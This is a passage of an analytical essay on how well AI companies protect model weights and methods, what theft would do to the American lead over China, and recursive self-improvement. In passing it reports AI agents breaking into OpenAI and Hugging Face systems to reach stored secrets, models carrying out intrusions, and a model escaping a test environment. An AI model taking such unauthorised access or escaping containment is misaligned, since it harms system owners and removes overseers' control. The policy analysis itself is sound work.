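Suppose AI raised the yearly gain from methods from threefold to ninefold for both sides, while chips continued to provide a fivefold gain. A secret that provides a threefold gain would then give its owner a lead of 3.5 months instead of 4.9. The owner's advantage in ability would stay the same, because both sides would make as much progress in 3.5 months as they would in 4.9 months at the slower pace.

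If only the leader speeds up, however, its effective compute would grow three times as much each year as the rival's, adding 4.9 months to the lag every year. Epoch AI thinks the gap could widen even if the leader's chip advantage stays the same, because leading companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research.

Secrets might also become easier to keep. Shlegeris expects that a company whose own AI has put it clearly ahead would feel less pressure to release its models, and that gossip might stop too. Rivals would lose the hints they now get from product launches and would have to rely more on their own discoveries. A rival five months behind could use AI researchers about as good as the leader's were five months earlier, but with fewer chips it couldn't run as many.

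## How well private labs guard their weights and methods

A rival that can't rediscover a method can try to steal either the method or the finished model. Its chances depend on its own skill as well as the company's defences, so RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) rates security by the strongest attacker the defences would probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended this scale from model weights to methods in 2026.

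### Five attackers, five levels

The 2024 framework draws on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from frontier AI companies. It lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to a model's weights. They range from running unauthorised code and stealing passwords to bribing employees, entering buildings and tampering with a supplier's products. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 against real targets.

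RAND then sorts attackers into five classes by people, time and money. Each security level should stop most operations by the class with the same number:

| Level | Attacker | Main demands for weights | Added demands for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, access logs | Intrusion monitoring on key computers |
| 2 | A skilled professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
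| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a hostile employee | Very few people with access, through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence | Formal compartments; no personal devices for AI research; screening of new staff |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's support | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers | Encrypted barriers between compartments; shielded rooms; limits on travel and remote work |
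| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, $1 billion and a top state's tools | A network with no outside connection, except for copies in use; eight independent layers | Security clearances; all work at approved sites; housing on site |

Each level includes everything below it. A hostile employee belongs to class 3 despite having little money, because they start with access that outsiders might need months to get.

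The top security levels are much harder to breach because they have more layers. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through two is one in 100, through four is one in 10,000 and through eight is one in 100 million. These odds hold only if the layers are independent, and in practice one software flaw or one corrupt administrator can open several at once.

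Even a company that meets a level is not safe from attackers of that class, because they can try repeatedly. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 class-4 operations a year. Suppose that a company's defences stop 95 percent of them and that it faces ten in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40 percent.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and disagreed most about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible". It saw no way to defend an internet-connected system with off-the-shelf products against a determined and capable state. Companies have to connect their models to the internet to sell them.

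### One file, many heads

The large size of a weights file makes it easier to protect. A company can keep the file on a few servers, count the copies and limit how fast data can leave. At a limit of one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes nearly 12 days to get out, while a thousand-word description of a secret method takes a few milliseconds.

The same connection may have to carry the model's answers to customers. A service that produces a million tokens per second needs about four megabytes per second for the text alone. A thief who could hide stolen data in 1 percent of that traffic would need about 290 days to extract a terabyte, by which time the model would be old, but only three days if they could use all of it. This may be why some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others considered them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

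Most of them agreed on *confidential computing*, which keeps the weights encrypted in memory even while the chips use them. In mid-2024 the technology was not yet ready for routine use with large models.

A company can't lock up its methods the way it can lock up its weights, because engineers need the methods in code, documents and chats, and also remember them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for methods. They carried over 38 from the work on weights and added six, most of which involve watching or talking to people. For example, an attacker might draw out information in a friendly conversation, get it from a former employee, or read a stranger's laptop screen on a train.

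Twenty experts contributed to this study, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They ranked spying through people as the most serious threat. They also judged that even amateurs could use several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and employees who can be tricked. However, the study lists only one participant with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the panel was better placed to judge the attacks than how much the defences would slow research.

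The study's main remedy is *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing up knowledge so that no employee has all of it. Suppose 500 researchers all know a company's 20 most valuable secrets, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 39 percent, and any leak gives away all 20. If the company instead splits the researchers into ten groups of 50 and gives each group a different two secrets, a leak is just as likely but gives away only two.

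AI tools can undo a company's efforts to keep each team's secrets from other teams. An internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's secret when answering another team's question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier companies already worry about this.

### Where the companies stand

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed in a February 2024 talk that most leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. In the talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish also said that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen.

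Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 fits the upper end of that range. The company described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It aimed them mainly at skilled attackers without state backing, roughly the outsiders in class 3.

The public can learn from a commitment like this which attackers a company intends to stop, but not whether it would succeed. RAND noted in 2024 that the companies' voluntary safety policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. It also accepted that companies cannot responsibly publish every detail of their defences.

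The evidence from 2026 is indirect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many companies have probably implemented levels 1 and 2 for their methods and could likely begin level 3 now. Methods therefore seem less well protected than weights. In November, Anthropic said it wanted stronger security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, but it did not say what level it had reached.

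An incident at OpenAI also suggests weak internal barriers. In July, AI agents broke into both Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets (a software term that usually means passwords and digital keys), according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). No rival was involved, but a level-3 system is supposed to withstand an attacker who already has some access.

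Leading American companies are probably near level 3 for weights and somewhat lower for methods, and there is no good public evidence that any of them has reached level 4. The agencies they most need to keep out are in classes 4 and 5. Ladish thinks the most advanced states can break into almost any target, but that each break-in takes enough resources that they have to choose among targets. If so, the companies' security depends partly on how many other targets those states want more, and frontier AI companies are unlikely to rank low.

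The companies' security also depends on their suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so their weights sit in data centres that other companies run. Ladish recalls that Chinese attackers obtained plans for the American F-35 fighter by first breaking into some of the less secure contractors, then using that access to reach others. Cloud providers such as Google and Microsoft are far better defended than a small aerospace supplier, but RAND lists both among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

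### Thefts, leaks and suspicions

The clearest proven theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Ding began copying confidential files in 2022, according to the indictment, and Google did not find out until late 2023. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI technology for the benefit of China, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

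On 1 September a judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). A single count of stealing trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison. A sentence this short is unlikely to deter someone who expects to found a company with the stolen material.

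The stolen secrets concerned the supercomputers on which Google trains and runs its models, not model weights. They covered how to make thousands of chips work together, which a rival with few chips would find hard to rediscover. The case does not show how much Ding's files helped anyone in China.

In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its AI designs from a forum where employees discussed them. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The company told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Nobody outside the company could check whether that was right. The public learned about the breach from the New York Times in July 2024.

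Model weights have also leaked. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. It cites Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024. Neither leak required a break-in at the developer, because Meta had already given LLaMA to outside researchers and Mistral had given its model to early customers.

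In the most publicized incidents of 2026, by contrast, the companies' own models carried out the intrusions. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks that summer after two such incidents, and that OpenAI paused some for two weeks. These cases raise doubts about how well the companies control their systems, but no rival is known to have gained anything from them.

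None of these cases involves a foreign state stealing the weights of a closed American model. American accusations against Chinese developers mostly concern copying models from the answers that companies sell, which doesn't require the weights.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, a number the public learned only from leaked documents. A 2017 RAND study, cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, found that a flaw unknown to the software's maker stays undisclosed for an average of 6.9 years after an attacker finds it.

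As an example, suppose that someone initially thinks it equally likely that a state has or has not stolen a frontier model, and that the public would have heard of such a theft with a probability of 20 percent. After hearing nothing, the probability of a theft should fall only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

or 44 percent.

The behaviour of Chinese companies is somewhat better evidence. If Anthropic's figures are right, Alibaba and Moonshot spent much of 2026 collecting Claude's answers through networks of disguised accounts. They would have had much less reason to do this if they had Claude's weights. An intelligence service might still have the weights and be keeping them for its own use, because sharing them would risk revealing the theft.

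### Why a company may spend too little

Suppose the theft of a model would cost its owner $10 billion in lost business and the whole country $100 billion. For $5 billion a year, the company could reduce the yearly chance of theft from 30 to 10 percent. The expected saving is $2 billion a year for the company and $20 billion for the country. The company would rationally decline to spend the money, even though the country should want it to.

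These amounts are made up, but there are good reasons to expect a gap. The company keeps its own copy after a theft and may lose few customers, since many American firms and agencies would not buy a stolen model from China. Everyone else bears the military consequences and the harm if criminals get the model. Safety training offers little protection once someone has the weights. Ladish's group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

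Competition makes the problem worse, because a foreign state needs to steal from only one company to get a frontier model. If five companies have similar models and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. Cutting the risk to 1 percent at one company lowers that chance only to 35 percent, while doing so at all five lowers it to 5 percent. A company that improves its security pays the full cost, but the country benefits little unless the others do the same.

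Ladish guesses that level 5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. If a company's effective compute fell in proportion, its rivals at home would have 1.5 times as much. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that puts the company behind by

ln(1.5) / ln(15) ≈ 0.15 years

or almost two months. This would matter a great deal to a company whose American competitors are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges the general problem. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse.

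### Reasons to expect better

Developers also have strong reasons of their own to protect a frontier model, since it is among their most valuable assets and a thief could use it to undercut their prices. Ladish expects these incentives to be enough for level 3 security, and perhaps for level 4 at some companies, but not for level 5.

In late November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. By the estimate above, a company would lose slightly more time than that by spending a third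 of its budget on level 5.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to use its chips for post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, because they don't know the original schedule. Even a real delay is not direct evidence of better security, which depends on what Anthropic does with the time.

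*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose after the announcement. This is evidence against the idea that any company that slows down will immediately lose investors' support. But share prices move for many reasons, so one day's rise doesn't prove that investors value security.

The pauses after the summer's incidents support the same conclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI, though close competitors, each stopped some training within a few weeks of the other. But both had just had embarrassing public failures, and a theft may not create the same pressure, because the company can fail to notice it or, like OpenAI in 2023, keep it quiet.

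### What levels 4 and 5 would cost

Level 3 is demanding, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare it with what security-conscious defence contractors already do. Levels 4 and 5 would change how an AI company works.

At level 4, researchers would have to report personal relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and work remotely only from approved places. They would also have to take regular holidays, so that a colleague covering for them could notice irregularities. The company would review their publications, set rules for their social media use and screen them when they left the building. The most sensitive work would take place in soundproof rooms shielded against radio signals, with no wireless internet.

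At level 5, nobody could work on protected methods from home or belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Each compartment would buy its equipment through separate channels, so one compromised supplier could not expose everything. If a critical system failed, engineers would have to leave it down rather than break the security rules to repair it.

The separation between compartments would probably hurt research the most, because many advances combine ideas from different teams. For example, an engineer who is making a model cheaper to run may need to know how another team trained it. Suppose that compartments slowed a company's progress in methods by a quarter. Methods would then add a factor of 3^0.75 ≈ 2.3 a year instead of 3, and effective compute would grow 11.4-fold instead of 15-fold. Each year the company would make only

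12 × ln(11.4) / ln(15) ≈ 10.8 months

of progress at the old pace, so it would fall another 1.2 months behind its original path every year. Buying locks and guards reduces a budget, but it doesn't compound in this way.

Stricter vetting would also make it harder to hire from abroad. American security clearances normally require citizenship, although RAND would accept an equivalent check for level 5. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and a rule that shut them out could send some home with their know-how to work for rivals. Vetting would still miss people who had no bad intentions when hired. Compartments are a better defence against those people because they limit what any single employee can take.

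Some experts in the 2026 study with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for shielded rooms and similar measures, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential. The intelligence experts may know of attacks that the others have never seen. They are also used to organisations that don't have to release a new product every few months.

A company can't wait until the danger is obvious to upgrade its security, because building and accrediting secure facilities can take years. In early 2024 Ladish cited a RAND estimate that the research needed for level 5 might take as long as five years, which would mean finishing in 2029 even if the work had begun then. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise companies that may need the top levels to start planning the slowest parts now.

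### What a government could add

RAND's 2024 report says that reaching level 5 will probably require help from the national security community. A government can run background checks that draw on intelligence files, warn a company that a foreign service is targeting it, and lend it testers who know how such services work. A company can hire former intelligence officers, but it can't get current intelligence by itself.

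A government could also solve the competitive problem by requiring the same security from every frontier developer. All would then bear roughly the same burden, and none would fall behind domestic rivals by being careful. RAND's security levels could be a starting point, although RAND stresses that they are not a complete standard. A company could meet every requirement on the list and still have a gap in its security, so inspectors would have to attempt break-ins as well as check paperwork.

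Past breaches suggest that putting AI research under government control would not by itself keep it secret. Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including many of the background files used to grant security clearances. RAND's list of organisations with severe breaches also includes several American intelligence agencies. These breaches don't prove that private security is better, because the agencies faced more determined attackers than most companies do.

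American officials can also act bluntly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The order took Claude Fable 5 offline for everyone until July. A security rule based on nationality could similarly disrupt a company with many foreign researchers.

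The same month, Anthropic reportedly had about half a dozen engineers working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. The two sides can evidently cooperate closely while in conflict. But helping an agency attack other countries' networks doesn't mean a company gets the agency's help defending its own, and it may make the company a more attractive target.

### Secrets that outsiders need to know

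Strict secrecy can also hide dangers. If a model deceives its testers or can help to build a weapon, the public has an interest in knowing, but a company that tightly restricts what each team can see may keep the finding even from most of its own staff. Researchers who can't see another team's work also can't spot its mistakes. RAND's level 2 for methods could help expose such problems because it requires protection for whistleblowers, but level 4 could help hide them because it gives the company control over what its employees publish.

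One way to reduce this conflict is to let in a few trusted outsiders. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation providing for evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees (discussed in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Each evaluator could leak secrets or become a target for spies, but a handful of vetted evaluators would add little risk at a company where hundreds of researchers already know its secrets.

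Companies can also disclose most information about dangers without revealing what a thief wants. For example, a company can report that its model broke out of a test environment, and what damage it did, without releasing the weights or explaining how it trained the model. Some findings are harder to separate from the company's secrets, such as a training method that is both more powerful and more dangerous than earlier ones. A company might have to share the details of those findings only with the government or its evaluators.

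## What theft would do to a national lead

No AI company has publicly shown that it can keep out a determined foreign state. If such a state stole the weights of the best American model and every method behind it, it could be running an equally good model within weeks. How long it kept up would depend on how much of the American lead came from those weights and methods, and how much came from chips it couldn't take.

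### The argument from weak security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that theft would erase the American lead in a manifesto published in June 2024. The argument runs through two of its chapters, Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* and Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*. It has four premises:

1. The lead rests on model weights and secret methods, which anyone who reaches them can copy.
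2. A capable state can copy them from private companies.
3. That state can put them to use.
4. The leader can't rebuild the gap in time.

If all four hold, the United States has no lasting lead without far stronger security, however much it invests.

Others have developed the argument since. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists to work out how a national AI project could be set up and secured. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) argues that Chinese models that benefit from copying could take some of American companies' future revenue. Those companies will spend roughly $700 billion this year on data centres and chips, and they need that revenue to pay for the next round.

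State-backed theft from private companies is plausible, given how they guard their weights and methods. The assumption that the lead rests on things a thief can copy is weaker, because it leaves out chips. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that chips would not hold China back for long, because Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he considered good enough. He expected electric power to become the tighter limit, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. So far chips have been the tighter limit, and in 2026 Nvidia will ship about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

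Aschenbrenner also expected American secrets to become worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of ten months and a hundredfold advantage to 20 months. Chinese models are only about four to eight months behind, and part of that gap comes from China's shortage of chips. American secrets may still be safe but worth much less than Aschenbrenner thought. Or China may already have most of them, through theft, publication or its own research, in which case the United States has kept a lead of several months without having those secrets to itself.

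### Weights and methods as loot

Stolen weights are useful almost immediately. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of 13 H100s, so even a small state could run a few copies. The thief can also train the model further or remove its safeguards. But the stolen model doesn't improve by itself, and it becomes less valuable when the leader builds its next one. Situational Awareness agrees about the models of its time, saying that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe wouldn't have helped China much.

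A stolen method takes longer to become useful than a stolen model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would have had no finished model, but could have made every language model they later trained more useful.

Methods are much easier to steal than weights. Dean (2025) estimates in *Security Forecast* that about 1,000 employees at a leading company have broad access to its methods and could probably reproduce secrets from memory.

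The value of a stolen method depends on who steals it. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Russian spies routinely take secrets from American companies but gain little from them, because Russia has no major AI project of its own. Such a state could still sell a method to one with the chips to use it.

### What the thief still lacks

The AI Futures Project accepts that methods leak constantly, and in its scenario China also steals a leading model's weights. It still expects China to remain three to six months behind through 2028. Its *Why America Wins* attributes this gap to computing power. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. It expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027.

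A fivefold national advantage in compute would give the leading American company only 1.5 to 2 times as much as its Chinese rival. The group assumes that China will pool two-thirds of its chips, or 10 percent of the world total, in one national project. American companies will continue to compete with each other, and the largest will have 15 to 20 percent. By the lag formula, the largest company's advantage would amount to a lead of only two to three months, which is at or below the bottom of the group's range.

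The estimated lag depends heavily on the assumption about pooling. If each country put all its chips into one project, the ratio would be five and the lag seven months. China has not pooled its chips very much, since Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and others still train their own models.

The group also argues that more researchers couldn't make up for China's shortage of chips, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model, 1,000 times as much research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, so a Chinese advantage of two to four times "barely even registers". That conclusion seems too strong. If talent and speed are related by a constant power, the exponent is

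ln(25) / ln(1,000) ≈ 0.47

and four times the talent would make research 4^0.47 ≈ 1.9 times as fast. The relation may be different for small increases, but a near doubling would be noticeable.

Chips also determine how much a country can do with a model once it has one. The researcher Lennart Heim makes this case in ChinaTalk's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year but thought this would matter less than people feared. A company with one production line can make as good a product as a competitor with ten, but the competitor can sell more of it at lower cost while trying out new products. In the same way, a country with more chips can run more AI systems, which Heim treats as workers. Heim says the United States could employ "roughly 10 times" as many as China, although Heim's figures for the two countries' shares of world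 compute, 77 and 12 percent, give a ratio of 6.4.

This is a good reply for work that needs many copies of the model, such as drug research or checking a country's software for flaws, but it is less convincing where a few copies are enough, such as for finding one way into a power company's network.

Theft could also reduce the leader's advantage in chips by cutting the revenue that pays for them. The Free Press reports that Airbnb and Coinbase already use Chinese models, so at least some American companies would buy from a rival. If lost sales slowed the growth of American compute from fivefold to fourfold a year, while Chinese compute still grew fivefold, a sevenfold American advantage would shrink to 5.6-fold in a year, and the lag would fall by about a month. The effect would be slow but would continue until the sales recovered.

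### Every secret, but a seventh of the chips

If a rival stole all American model weights and methods today and could run the stolen model immediately, it would draw level on the first day, even with only a seventh of the leader's chips. This scenario assumes that effective compute grows 15-fold a year on both sides.

The leader then trains something better. The rival can train new models with the same methods, but because it has fewer chips, they are at first worse than the one it stole. Its own models catch up with the stolen one after

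ln(7) / ln(15) ≈ 0.72 years

or 8.6 months. Until then, the stolen model is the best it has:

| Time after the theft | Rival's best model | Lag | Leader's effective compute, as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stolen | 0 | 1 |
| 3 months | Stolen | 3 months | 2.0 |
| 6 months | Stolen | 6 months | 3.9 |
| 8.6 months | Stolen or its own | 8.6 months | 7 |
| 12 months | Its own | 8.6 months | 7 |

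Theft closes the gap at once, but the gap returns to its full size in less than nine months. The rival could slow the gap's return by continuing to train the stolen model instead of starting afresh. By the time the rival's own training runs were as large as the one that produced the stolen model, combining the two might at best double its effective compute, a gain of three months.

The stolen methods have a longer effect. If the rival lacked secrets worth a factor of three before the theft, its total handicap was a factor of 21 and its lag was 13.5 months. With the stolen methods, its lag settles at 8.6 months. The lag stays there only if the rival also gets the leader's later discoveries or makes equally good ones. If the rival's effective compute grows tenfold a year instead of 15-fold, the gap takes ten months to reopen and then widens by almost two months every year.

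### Equal chips, but no secrets

Now suppose the rival has as many chips as the leader but none of its secrets. If those secrets are worth a factor of three, the rival is 4.9 months behind. That lead comes entirely from secrecy, so a complete leak would end it as soon as the rival had trained a model with the leaked methods, perhaps three months later.

After such a leak, the leader could get ahead again only by finding new methods. If its methods improve threefold a year and the rival finds nothing, the gap reopens by 4.9 months a year. If the rival's own discoveries improve its methods 1.7-fold a year, the gap reopens by only 2.5 months a year. With equal chips, the rival can run just as many experiments, so it might also find a method that the leader lacks and take the lead.

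Aschenbrenner's argument is much stronger here than for the rival with few chips. Stealing every file would not reduce a sevenfold advantage in chips, but one well-informed spy might be enough to end an advantage in methods. Secrets would matter more than the chips only if they were worth more than a factor of seven. That would require a lead of more than 21 months if methods improve threefold a year, or more than ten months at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year. OpenAI arguably had the beginnings of its reasoning method 14 months before DeepSeek released R1, so a lead of that length is possible, but it was in one method rather than a whole field of them.

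Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a larger lead, of 12 to 24 months, by closing the gaps in export controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models' answers. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China, which gives a lead of 10.6 months by the lag formula. Leads of 12 and 24 months need handicaps of 15 and 225, so something else would have to add a factor of between 1.4 and 20. Slower growth on the Chinese side could supply part of that factor. The upper end of Anthropic's range probably also requires American companies to keep their methods secret.

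Security slows research, so it reduces the lead it is meant to protect. *Situational Awareness* argues that working at 90 percent of the pace is better than having everything stolen and no advantage left. If security slowed progress in methods by 10 percent, the leader would lose about half a month of progress a year, which is small next to the five-month lead its secrets provide. But theft wouldn't take away the leader's advantage in chips, and the slowdown may be larger. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that security strong enough to stop a state would slow research a lot. If it slowed progress in methods by a quarter, the losses would add up to five months after about four years.

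### What spies saved the Soviet Union

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of a state stealing the central secret of a rival's weapons programme. The spy Klaus Fuchs supplied the design, including a sketch with the important dimensions, and the Soviet Union tested its copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

The Stanford historian David Holloway studied the Soviet bomb programme using Soviet archives and interviews with its scientists. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book, estimates that Soviet scientists could have finished a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without stolen information. On that estimate, espionage saved roughly two or three of the six or seven years the work would otherwise have taken after 1945. History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* cites a biography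 of Norwood that puts the saving at five years, but it calls the biography controversial, and the biographer was Norwood's friend.

Even with the design, the Soviet Union needed four years, largely because it lacked materials and factories. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, which by one account saved a year on their first experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it. According to a popular history on the website Weapons and Warfare, problems with the plutonium reactor delayed the test by 18 months. If that is right, this one industrial problem added more than half as much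 time as the spies had saved.

Intelligence also had little effect until the leadership acted on it. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but the German army was approaching the city, and the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin made the bomb a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

So far the case supports the reply about chips, but it also shows how a monopoly on materials can fail. In December 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. Once the Soviet Union made uranium a priority, it found large deposits in eastern Germany and eventually got as much as it needed. Chips are harder to find substitutes for, because making the most advanced ones requires EUV machines, which can't be mined. But a government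 that gave chips the priority Stalin gave uranium might accept costs that no company would.

The comparison also fails on how quickly theft helps and how long the stolen material stays useful. Fuchs stole a design, and the Soviet Union still had to build the bomb. Someone who steals model weights needs only chips to run them, so AI theft could work far faster. But a copy of the 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1949, while a four-year-old AI model is far out of date. A state that wants to stay level in AI therefore has to catch up again every few months, whereas the Soviet Union had to reach a fixed goal only once.

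In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses a different episode to show that secrecy can work. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite was suitable for a reactor and reluctantly agreed not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe soon made a faulty measurement and wrongly ruled graphite out. With no published result to correct the error, the German project chose heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says ultimately doomed it. The secret probably did matter, but Holloway points to other weaknesses. The German project was fragmented, and Holloway has seen an estimate that it employed only about 1,000 people. When the armaments minister asked its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum.

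### Stealing more than once

A rival could prevent the gap from reopening by stealing each new model. If it steals one every six months and needs a month to get it running, its lag rises from one month to seven and then drops back to one, averaging four months. If it steals one every three months, its lag averages 2.5 months. Stealing one a year would help much less, because a rival with a seventh of the chips would be the full 8.6 months behind for part of each year, and its lag would average about six months. Chinese developers are already about that far behind, without any publicly known theft of a closed American model's weights.

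The leader can respond after it detects a theft. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence expects only one chance to steal the weights, because the American company will notice and improve its security. The spies take the model in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. The company detects the transfer, the government adds military and intelligence staff to its security team, and China has to train its own models from then on. If the company never noticed, the thief could return to steal the next model.

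Methods suit repeated theft better, since one employee can pass on new ideas for years. Dean assumes that about 0.5 percent of staff with access to a company's secrets are compromised, roughly the rate of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. A company with 1,000 such employees would have five. If it cut access to 200 people, there would still be a 63 percent chance of at least one:

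1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A rival with a permanent source like this would lose little time on methods, but it would still be held back by its chips.

A state that expects only one chance to steal the weights has to decide when to use it. Suppose next year's model would be worth five times as much to it as today's, and a theft today has a 60 percent chance of success. Waiting is better if the chance of success next year is above 12 percent. A state that expects much more from future models may therefore choose not to steal today's, so the absence of a known theft is weak evidence of what it would do at a critical moment.

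### Theft just before a decisive use

After a theft, the leader needs months to rebuild its advantage, which is too slow if the thief can do lasting damage in weeks. A few copies of a model might be enough to break into a country's power grid or help design a biological weapon, and the leader's additional chips don't prevent this. The thief could even be a country that could not build a frontier model itself, and Situational Awareness names Russia, Iran and North Korea.

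The leader can still use the time before a theft to prepare. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with its help than in all of 2025. A thief who stole the model afterwards would have found fewer security bugs in Firefox. This kind of preparation doesn't protect old equipment that nobody patches.

Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of an AI that can do AI research, just before its owner uses it to build something far more capable. The thief would start from the same point as the leader, but with fewer chips. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese project has 10 percent of the world's compute and the leading American company has 20 percent. After stealing the weights, China progresses at half the American pace, mainly because it has less compute. Some months later, China is two months behind, and its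 AI speeds up research tenfold, while the American company's AI speeds it up 25-fold. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* imagines a similar theft by Chinese state hackers when China's leading AI company is more than six months behind.

A thief working at half the leader's pace wins only if the leader stops or slows down. Suppose the decisive step takes the leader two months and the thief four. The leader can then spend almost two months on safety tests and still finish first. Situational Awareness suggests that a comfortable lead would leave room for six additional months of safety research. With that pause, the leader would need eight months and would finish four months after the thief. To pause for six months and still finish first, the leader would have to work more than four times as fast as the thief, so that the thief needed more than eight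 months.

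## Whether a short lead can become a lasting one

A lead of a few months stays that short only while both sides improve at similar speeds. AI research done by AI could change this. Better models would find better methods, which would in turn make better models, a loop AI researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. A company that started slightly ahead would then pull away. In the strongest version of this argument, a five-month lead at the right moment becomes permanent.

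A short lead can become a lasting one only if the leader's progress speeds up its later research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The rival must also fail to get the leader's discoveries.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, follow an improvement around the loop. More efficient methods make a model more capable, a more capable model adds to the company's research effort, and more research effort produces more efficient methods. For each step they ask by what percentage the output rises when the input rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the three answers gives the strength of the loop:

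*s* = (methods gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from methods)

If the company adds no people or chips, progress in methods keeps accelerating when *s* is above 1 and slows down when *s* is below 1.

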